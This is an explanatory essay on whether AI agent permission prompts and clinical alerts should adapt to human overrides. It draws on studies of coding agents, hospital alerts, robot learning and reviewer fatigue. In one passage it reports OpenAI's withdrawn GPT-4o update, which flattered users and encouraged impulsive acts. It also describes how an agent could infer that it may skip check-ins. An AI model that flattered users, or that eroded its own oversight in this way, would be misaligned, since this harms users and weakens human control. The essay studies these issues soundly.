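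They describe a person by a goal *R* and a *planner* *P*, which is whatever process turns the goal into behavior, including all the person's biases and lapses. If *B* is the behavior, then

*P*(*R*) = *B*.

The observer sees only the behavior *B*, and for any goal, some planner would turn that goal into *B*. For example, a user would approve every command if they wanted every command to run and chose perfectly, if they wanted every command stopped and always made the worst possible choice, or if they had no goal and simply approved everything.

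Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the behavior, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. But the program for "the person wants to do whatever the person does" is only a few lines longer than that, so this empty explanation is among the simplest available.

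A sensible explanation also ties with its opposite. Let −*P* be a planner that treats any goal as *P* would treat the reverse of that goal. Then

(−*P*)(−*R*) = *P*(*R*) = *B*.

Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether someone is competently pursuing a goal or incompetently pursuing its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the empty ones, because it must specify each human bias in detail. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation could be the shortest.

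Breaking the tie requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People make them about each other all the time. A planted danger depends on the assumption that no developer wants the agent to run a clearly destructive command. Another might be that someone who approves a long command in half a second has not judged it.

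Evidence about how a person decides can also help reveal their motive. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win and be relying on her cards, or she may want Bob to win and be relying on his confidence. An observer who could see whether she had considered her cards or Bob's confidence would know her motive, provided they understood what her thoughts referred to. For a permission prompt, a record of whether the user opened the full command would provide roughly similar evidence.

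Software can still learn from overrides despite this result, because every practical system makes some assumption of this kind. Software that stores each override as "this block was wrong" assumes that people always do what they want to do, which is a poor assumption when *m* is 0.864.

### Hedwig's 90 percent mark

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for permission. After each approval or denial, it updates a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The model has 13 inputs, including the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether it involves security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar changes.

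The model gives each proposed action a score. In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig went ahead without comment above 0.90, went ahead but listed the action for later review between 0.20 and 0.90, and stopped to ask only below 0.20. If the score is roughly the chance of approval, Hedwig would go ahead with an action scored 0.25, which the developer was three times as likely to refuse as to approve.

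If a developer's overall approval rate is 90 percent or higher, Hedwig also infers that the developer generally prefers fewer check-ins. It records this preference and skips its usual pause before carrying out low-risk plans. A Claude Code user at the reported average of 97 percent would pass that threshold, although that average covers single actions, not plans.

Several features limit the damage. Hedwig first checks *hard constraints*, such as a ban on changing files in a certain folder, and the program enforces them regardless of the language model's output or the learned score. Hedwig still pauses for plans that involve security, even when approval is high. Developers can also inspect what Hedwig has inferred and withdraw a permission. Erosion can therefore affect only protections that nobody has written down as hard constraints, though few developers will think of every danger in advance.

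The researchers tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. Hedwig asked the cautious developer for approval six times, covering all four changes that an AI judge thought this developer would want to check. It asked the permissive one four times, though the judge thought no check was necessary, so if anything it asked too often.

But the test could not have detected constraint erosion. Shukla and colleagues generated each developer's approvals from that developer's stated preferences, so neither developer ever approved anything by mistake. They have not yet tested Hedwig in a user study, where real developers would sometimes approve things because they were tired or hurried.

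### Predicting the click

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which personal data people would let an AI assistant share. They had roughly 200 people imagine training an assistant and answer requests, such as one to send a bank account number to a tax program. Their model combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people.

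The model predicted 85.1 percent of participants' answers correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when it was limited to its confident predictions, which were 25.9 percent of the total. Always predicting "allow" would have been right 69 percent of the time, because participants allowed that share of the requests. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the model was right only 66.9 percent of the time.

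These figures measure agreement with people's answers, not safety. A program that approved every Claude Code command would agree with users 97 percent of the time and stop nothing. A model that perfectly predicted the clicks of Anthropic's testers would reproduce their mistakes and approve 86 percent of dangerous commands.

When participants in the data-sharing study wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues apparently excluded unneeded data when they tested the model, so its accuracy doesn't show how it would handle requests for such data, which are the ones a permission check most needs to catch.

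Their labels are still better than ordinary clicks. The model learned only from "always share" and "never share" answers, not from "yes, but ask me next time", so people had at least stated a lasting preference. Sharing one's music history is also largely a matter of taste, so a person's answer comes close to being the right one, whereas taste has no bearing on whether a command will destroy a database.

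### Thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI

User approval can also weaken a restraint built into a model's training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of its April 2025 release. The update had made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

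OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several *reward signals* and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new training signal can outweigh a restraint that is still in place. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer two points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. The honest answer scores higher overall as long as the ratings make up less than 40 percent of the total score, but above that share, training favors the flattering answer.

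Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and the company released the update. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the training, so it was a poor check on whether those ratings were misleading. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was "the wrong call".

A thumbs-up is not an override of a block, and the effect of the ratings is hard to isolate because OpenAI changed several things at once. Users could also see the sycophantic answers, and the problem was clear within two days of the full release. When a permission system stops showing a warning, users may not notice anything until the harm occurs.

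### The case for rules that adapt

A rule that never changes can protect people less than one that loosens. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues sometimes bypasses permission prompts because otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Many Claude Code users and some air traffic units have also switched off their blocks, including valid ones. People who leave a noisy rule on may stop reading its alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* attributes some of the mistaken overrides in Seoul to this.

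Asking less often might even make up for a badly chosen cut. In the five-band example, users like Anthropic's testers would refuse about 37 of the 272 dangerous commands if the software asked about all 1,000 commands. If it asked only about the most dangerous band, they would have to refuse 37 of the 140 dangerous commands in that band, or 26 percent, to stop as many. In the app store experiment by Vance and colleagues, the odds of heeding a real danger were about 2.2 times as high after at least a day without a warning. The same improvement would raise the testers' refusal rate from 13.6 percent to about 26 percent. The eroded rule would then stop about as many dangerous commands as the original, with a fifth of the interruptions. This is a rough comparison between two very different groups, but it shows that asking less often doesn't necessarily reduce protection.

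Some hospital software adapts without using overrides as training labels. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested a version of MedGuard, which uses machine learning to model how different specialties prescribe. It raised alerts on only 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55 percent of the alerts. Every accepted alert led to a change, though sometimes the doctor only added a missing diagnosis to the record. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the software made patients safer.

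Other rules do need repair, but learning from overrides would be a clumsy way to fix them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital admission alert that goes off by accident when an outpatient clinician opens a patient's record. A program trained on overrides might show the alert less often to everyone, including the doctors admitting the patient. A person who found the fault could turn off the alert for outpatient clinicians only.

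In the five-band example, the choice of label strongly affects how many valid blocks the software loses. When it counted the testers' approvals, it lost 132 of the 272 valid blocks. If it had data on how often each band's blocks were valid, it could drop only the first two bands, which would remove 400 of the 1,000 prompts and lose 12 valid blocks.

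## Ways to learn from overrides without weakening the rule

An expert's judgment of every block would be a better label than an override, but few organizations can pay for that. Overrides cost nothing extra to collect, and they contain some information about whether a block was valid as long as people override false blocks more often than valid ones. Software can use that information safely only if habitual clicking can't change the rule.

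### Weighting each override

The simplest repair is to stop counting all overrides equally. A company can estimate *m*, the chance that its operators override a valid block, by planting dangers, and *c*, the chance that they override a false one, by planting actions it knows are harmless. Each override then multiplies the odds that a block was false by *c*/*m*, and each refusal to override multiplies them by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *m*).

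Suppose three developers see the same command, which is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Two of them are like Anthropic's testers, with an *m* of 0.864 and a *c* of 0.97, and both approve it. The third has an *m* of 0.20 and the same *c*, and refuses. The odds that the block was false become

1 × 1.12 × 1.12 × 0.0375 = 0.047,

so the command is dangerous with a probability of about 95 percent. A majority vote would have let it run.

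The same measurements can turn an override rate into an estimate of the rule's validity. Solving the earlier equation for *π* gives

*π* = (*c* − *r*)/(*c* − *m*).

At an override rate of 93 percent, *π* is about 5 percent if the operators are like the third developer and 38 percent if they are like the testers. The second estimate is sensitive to small changes in *c* because the testers' *c* and *m* are so close together. If *c* were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the second estimate would drop to 23 percent, while the first would drop only to 3 percent.

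People's reliability also changes, as it did within three weeks in the app store experiment, so a company would have to keep planting dangers to measure it. Measuring one person's reliability well can take hundreds of planted dangers, as it did with airport screeners, so most companies could weight overrides only by the reliability of a group.

### Learning reliability from disagreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate people's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They developed it for medical records, where several observers may record different things about the same patient. Using the method on safety blocks would require several people to respond independently to each block.

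The method starts with a guess about which blocks are valid, perhaps by majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each person's *m* and *c*, then uses those estimates to recalculate the chance that each block is valid. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), three people are enough to estimate *π* and each person's *m* and *c* if their responses are informative and their errors are independent. This is plausible because the log provides as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three people can respond to a block in eight combinations, and the shares of the eight add up to 100 percent, so the log provides seven independent numbers for the seven unknowns. Two people would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

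Even with three people, two opposite answers fit the data, and one of them treats every valid block as false and every false block as valid. Choosing between them requires an assumption, such as that people override false blocks more often than valid ones. This assumption is a modest example of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann proved necessary.

Estimating *m* and *c* separately can be more accurate than giving each person a single reliability score. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which three people labeled each item and made different kinds of mistakes at different rates. A majority vote and a vote weighted by each person's overall reliability both recovered 79.4 percent of the true labels, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1 percent. A single score would be especially misleading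 for permission prompts. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a developer who approves everything is right 97 percent of the time, but those approvals give no information about which commands are harmless.

The method's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that this assumption suits slips and inattention but not biases related to what people are labeling. Colleagues who have learned from one another to click past a certain alert share such a bias. Suppose three doctors each override 30 percent of valid blocks and 97 percent of false ones. If their errors are independent, a unanimous override raises the odds that a block was false 34-fold. If they all make the same errors, it raises the odds only 3.2-fold, because the second and third doctors' overrides add no information.

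The method can also make a knowledgeable person look incompetent. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to people's safety ratings and found that it treated legitimate minority disagreement as error. A specialist who overrides an alert that two generalists heed could lose influence in the same way, even though the specialist may be the only one with private information. ExpertTest, which looks for such information by comparing nearly identical cases, would be a useful check before anyone discounts the specialist.

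Known answers help with both problems. *VGGSounder* (2025), which describes a set of labeled video clips for testing AI models, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used each labeler's record on that subset as the starting estimate of their error rates. A hospital could do the same with planted dangers and a few hundred expert-reviewed alerts. It would still need to show some alerts to several doctors, because an ordinary log contains only one person's response to each block.

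### Corrections that fit no available rule

Some overrides have a good reason that the software has no way to represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem with a robot arm that carried a cup over a table. When a person pushed the arm to correct it, the robot changed its goals to fit the push. But if the person pushed to keep the cup upright and the robot tracked only the cup's height above the table, the robot wrongly concluded that the person wanted a different height.

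The researchers' remedy is to measure how well the robot's own list of goals explains a push. The robot first works out how the push, *u*, changed the things it tracks, such as the height. It then calculates the gentlest push, *u*\*, that would have made the same change. Someone who only wanted to lower the arm would push straight down, so a hard sideways push suggests another purpose. The robot's confidence in its explanation is

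*β* = *k* / (2*λ*(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)),

where *k* is the number of directions in which the arm can be pushed and *λ* represents how much people dislike effort. The closer the real push is to the gentlest one, the higher the confidence. From *β* the robot estimates the probability that the push is explainable, and it scales down its learning accordingly. At a probability near zero, it hardly changes its goals at all.

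Twelve people tried this method and an ordinary one that learned fully from every push. When the robot's model included the feature they were correcting, the two methods did about equally well. When it didn't, this method brought the robot's behavior significantly closer to what was intended, and people reported less unintended learning. They did not feel that the robot completed the task any better, which makes sense because it still couldn't represent what they wanted.

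A hospital could apply the same idea to the QT alert. Suppose the software has data on the drugs, the doses and the patient's age, but not on whether an ECG is arranged. Overrides by careful doctors would then have little relation to its data. If the software had to fit a pattern to them anyway, it might pick up a chance one, such as fewer overrides for patients in their sixties. It would do better to leave the rule unchanged and report that relevant data is missing.

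The method fails when corrections made for a reason missing from the software also fit a reason it includes. Bobu and colleagues asked people to move the cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, which the robot did not track. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, which it did track, so the robot inferred with confidence that they cared about the laptop. The more reasons a program can represent, the more often one of them will fit by accident. The researchers also concede that the method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong assumption about how people behave.

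Habit is a worse problem for this method. If someone approves every prompt, their overrides are easy to explain, because the rule "never ask" fits every click. Checking whether overrides make sense therefore protects against missing information but very little against habit, so a company would still need planted dangers.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot ask people for the demonstrations it needed. They point out that if people carry a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. Their method looks for features that vary more than they would if people were attending to them. The robot then tells people which feature it is uncertain how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations.

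In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the robot's learned goal by 0.021 on a normalized scale. The goal got worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they only watched the robot's current behavior first. The researchers always named the feature that needed attention, so the study tested the value of the question, not the robot's ability to find the feature. In simulations, the method did better than asking about features at random.

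Similarly, if a developer has approved deletions in both temporary and shared folders, a permission system could ask whether the folder matters before treating it as irrelevant. This question takes longer to answer than an approval prompt, but the developer might need to answer it only once.

### One mistake that cannot be undone

Software can also rely too heavily on people's corrections. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that learn a safety limit from simple corrections such as "up" or "left". (MPC, or model predictive control, means the robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead.) The robot starts with a large set of possible limits, and each correction permanently removes those that conflict with it. The robot then tries a limit near the middle of those that remain, so that the next correction removes a large share whichever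 way it points.

If the limit has *n* adjustable numbers, each correction removes at least 1/*n* of the remaining possibilities. In a simulated pendulum task, the method needed about 12 corrections, while one that adjusted its estimate gradually needed about 240. Fifteen people then used the faster method to steer a simulated drone through a gate and a simulated robot arm through a slot, and succeeded in 89 percent of trials on each task.

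Wrong corrections were the main reason for the failures. In one trial, the drone needed to fly lower, but the person first pressed "up". That removed the right answer, and no later correction could restore it. Successful trials took about 16 corrections on average, so one unrecoverable mistake in about every 140 corrections would be enough to explain all the failures.

The paper suggests allowing each correction a margin of error or filtering out likely mistakes first, but leaves both to future work. Multiplying odds avoids permanent removal, since later evidence can always reverse an earlier update. Learning is also slower, but that seems acceptable when people approve 86 percent of dangerous commands.

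A correction can also arrive too late. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a simulated car by letting a person take over the controls. When the person took over, the car might already have been steering out of trouble, and the software would record the right action as the fault. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing an action according to how much it differed from the person's. Permission systems need a similar precaution when a user stops an agent several steps after it went wrong.

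### Reading a rule for its purpose

The written rule is evidence too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a robot's written goal as a clue to what its designer wanted, not as a complete statement of it. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, expects her robot to encounter only dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her instructions don't mention, and if it followed them literally, it might drive straight through.

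The method, *inverse reward design*, needs the written goal, a description of the setting Alice had in mind and a set of goals she might really have had. It assumes that designers tend to write instructions that work well in the setting they are thinking of. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(true goal | written goal) ∝ *P*(written goal | true goal) × *P*(true goal),

where the first factor on the right is larger the better the written goal serves the true one in that setting. Alice's setting had no lava, so "lava is harmless" and "lava is terrible" would have led to the same behavior there. Her instructions therefore give no reason to prefer either. The robot then chooses the route that does best under the worst of the goals that remain plausible, and avoids the lava.

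Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this method on small grid maps. The map Alice designed for had no lava, and the new one had 5 percent lava. The method greatly reduced the number of routes through lava. It worked less well when software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had more trouble working out both which goals would fit Alice's setting and how uncertain to be about them.

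The same reasoning limits what approvals can prove. If developers approve an agent's deletions on test machines, their approvals fit both "deletions are fine everywhere" and "deletions are fine where nothing important is stored". The approvals can't favor one explanation over the other until the agent works somewhere else. A log that recorded where each override happened would show that there was no evidence about live servers, even after many approvals.

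Caution about everything new can block harmless or useful things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The Boston hospitals' alert about blood tests for patients on cyclosporine also appeared for those who used it only as eye drops, a case its designers had apparently overlooked. A program that assumed the worst about unforeseen cases would have kept the alert for these patients. The researchers expect that robots will have to ask the designer about such cases, and the alert's designers could have answered in a minute. The researchers also assume that designers make simple, unbiased errors, which is doubtful for rules that committees write after an accident.

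### Proposals for people to decide

Hospitals often leave changes to alerts to a committee of doctors, pharmacists and software staff. The committee can use overrides to choose which alerts to review, but overrides alone wouldn't change an alert. For each alert under review, the staff would examine a sample of cases, both overridden and heeded, find out what happened to the patients, and then propose to keep, repair or remove the alert.

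A committee can review only a few alerts each month, so it needs to choose them carefully. Those that draw irritated comments would be a good place to start, because such comments pointed to faulty rules at the Boston hospitals. The committee should also consider each ward separately, since the doctors and pharmacists in Rotterdam could not agree on any alert to turn off throughout the hospital.

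Committees are slow, so doctors may spend months clicking past an alert known to be broken. An obvious fault, like the one that treated the word "hemolyzed" as a missing potassium result, should be fixed without waiting for a meeting. Committees can also loosen a rule gradually, as NASA's reviews did, if they compare each change only with the last one. And a committee that accepts nearly every proposal may be no more attentive than a doctor who overrides nearly every alert. Its chair could check by slipping in a fake proposal to relax a plainly sound rule.

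### Narrow exceptions and uneven evidence

When software changes a rule by itself, it can limit the damage by changing as little as possible. An exception might cover one command in one folder for 30 days. If the folder's contents became important on a random day in that period, the outdated exception would last another 15 days on average. Many Claude Code users have written much broader rules that allow any program in a given language to run. A rule without an expiry date also stays in force until somebody remembers to remove it.

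Software should usually need more evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten it, and we can use reliability weighting to calculate how much more. For people like Anthropic's testers, it takes about 13 approvals to cancel one refusal because each approval changes the odds so little, while for the more discerning developer in the earlier example it takes about two.

Shukla and colleagues give an example in which Hedwig tightens its checks on one file after three denials and relaxes them on another after five approvals. If these decisions came from people like the testers, five approvals would raise the odds of safety only 1.8-fold, while three denials would lower them about 90-fold.

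Uneven evidence doesn't have to make a rule stricter forever. If people like the testers saw 100 harmless commands of the same kind, they would typically approve 97 and refuse 3, and together these responses would raise the odds that this kind of command is safe about 800-fold. That figure holds only if the responses are independent. A developer who gave all 97 approvals from habit would probably have approved 97 dangerous commands too, so software should require approvals from several people.

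A fixed rule that tightens after one refusal and loosens after 100 approvals in a row would end up making the software ask about nearly everything. With 3 percent of harmless commands refused by mistake, runs of 100 approvals would be rare. Reason describes the same tendency in rule writers who forbid a little more after each accident.

Some rules should never change in response to override logs. To show that a disaster is unlikely enough, a company would need tens of thousands of harmless overrides of a single command, and few companies will ever log that many. People can still change such a rule after studying how the danger arises.

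### Watching what the rule no longer stops

A loosened rule produces fewer blocks, and so less evidence about whether loosening it was right. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that methods for learning from corrections may treat the absence of a correction as an endorsement. After a rule is loosened, software using such a method can easily mistake a command the user never saw for one the user endorsed.

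The remedy is to keep reviewing a random sample of the formerly blocked actions. Suppose an agent now runs 10,000 commands a month that it used to ask about. If experts review a random 200 and find that 8 should have been stopped, the company can estimate that about 400 of the 10,000 were dangerous, with a plausible range of about 170 to 770. If they find none, the share of dangerous commands is probably below 1.5 percent.

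The sample should go to people with time to check it. If the software showed the prompts again to users with an *m* of 0.864, they would approve about seven of the eight dangerous commands, and the company would conclude that there was almost no problem. Reviewers can check reversible actions afterwards without interrupting anyone. They have to check irreversible actions beforehand, which takes as much time as an ordinary prompt.

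Random checks are poor at finding rare disasters. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a monthly sample of 200 will usually find none for years, which is another reason not to relax rules against the most serious dangers based on overrides. Random checks are better at detecting changes in circumstances. If a company tightened the rule whenever the share of dangerous commands in the sample passed an agreed limit, it could correct a bad decision to loosen the rule.

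### How many blocks a person can check

The methods so far try to interpret people's responses correctly, but asking fewer questions may improve the responses. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who grows tired while checking a coding agent's actions. Turan wrote and labeled 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult: 42 safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that the agent should never take. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the reviewer saw only those above a threshold.

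The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20 percent. Turan then varied the threshold to see how many dangerous actions got through, either because the reviewer never saw them or was too tired to catch them.

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Share of actions reviewed at the safest threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Let through if every action is reviewed |
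|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was less safe than reviewing a well-chosen part. In the model, suppose the reviewer is starting to tire and ten dangerous actions are still to come. One extra review makes the reviewer two percentage points less likely to catch each of the ten, so the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer of them on average. The extra review is worthwhile only if the action has at least about a 20 percent chance of being dangerous.

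The result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, while Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work. The exact percentages therefore don't show how often a real agent should ask.

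The general shape is more believable, because refusals in Anthropic's study fell after 50 or more prompts and a day's rest helped the students in the app store. But it depends on choosing well what to leave out. Turan's language model had to flag nearly all the safe actions to avoid missing any dangerous ones. Three reviewers simulated by a language model, each with a different attitude to risk, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky (*κ* = 0.52). A team without a reliable way to rank actions by danger could reduce fatigue and still let more harm through.

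### Google's effective false positives

Google's engineers have taken almost the opposite approach to warnings from *static analysis*, which looks for mistakes in a program without running it. They call a warning an *effective false positive* if developers see it and do nothing, even if it correctly identifies a bug. They treat this as a fault in the tool, and its makers have to improve the warning or withdraw it.

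This definition makes sense as a measure of usefulness. A warning that everybody ignores, for whatever reason, fixes no bugs and distracts from warnings that might. The definition also keeps toolmakers from blaming developers when messages are confusing. The Chrome experiments support holding toolmakers responsible, since a new layout alone made people heed far more certificate warnings.

Counting ignored warnings as false is reasonable when a missed problem is easy to fix, tests or colleagues are likely to catch it later, and the person who ignores the warning knows enough to judge it. Many warnings about code meet these conditions, but most warnings about serious drug interactions do not, because the patient bears the harm and there may be no later check. If a company applied Google's definition to Anthropic's planted command, it would classify 86 percent of the blocks as false even though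 all of them were valid.

When an "effective false positive" occurs in a dangerous setting, designers should therefore improve the block rather than weaken the rule. They could make the warning clearer, show it less often or send it to somebody else. They can't tell from ignored warnings whether the action is dangerous.

### A decision procedure for one rule

A hypothetical company requires its coding agent to ask a developer before deleting any database table. Developers see 2,000 prompts a month about the test database, approve 96 percent of them, and complain about being asked. Software that drops a rule when approvals reach 90 percent would drop this one.

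The company first decides which actions are so dangerous that overrides should never relax the rule. Deletions from the live database could lose customers' records for good, so the agent must always ask before making one and a second engineer must agree, however many earlier deletions engineers have approved.

For the test database, the company plants 100 deletions that are clearly wrong and 100 that are clearly harmless, spread over many developers. They approve 60 of the first and 98 of the second, so *m* is about 0.60 and *c* about 0.98. The estimated validity is

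*π* = (0.98 − 0.96)/(0.98 − 0.60) = 5 percent.

If *c* were really 0.96, the estimate would be zero, so the estimate is too uncertain to act on. It does suggest that some of the prompts matter, and the company has experts review a random sample, including deletions that developers refused.

The developers' comments point to a distinction the rule doesn't make, between deleting a table the agent created in the same session and deleting an older table, which colleagues may be using. The first kind accounts for 1,400 of the 2,000 prompts, and the second for the other 600. The experts review 300 of each.

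| | Agent's own tables | Older tables |
|---|---|---|
| Valid blocks among 300 reviewed | 0 | 48 |
| Estimated validity | below 1% | 16% |
| Cost of a wrong deletion | 20 minutes | 8 hours |
| Average time a prompt saves | under 5 seconds | 31 minutes |

The last row multiplies the validity by the loss from a wrong deletion and by 0.40, the chance that a developer refuses a valid block. A prompt takes about 30 seconds to answer, so asking is well worth the time for older tables but not for the agent's own.

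The company's engineers approve a 90-day exception that lets the agent delete tables without asking, but only in the test database and only if it created them in the same session. The agent keeps backups of what it deletes, and an expert checks a random 5 percent of the deletions, about 70 a month. A single harmful deletion prompts an investigation. The exception ends early if more than about 6 percent are harmful, because above that rate asking would again be worth the interruption.

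Developers now see 600 prompts a month instead of 2,000. A month later, the company plants another 100 dangerous deletions to test whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully. If *m* is still near 0.60, the prompt for older tables needs a new design or a second reviewer. Dropping the whole rule at the 90 percent mark would have removed about 96 valid blocks a month, including about 38 that developers were heeding.
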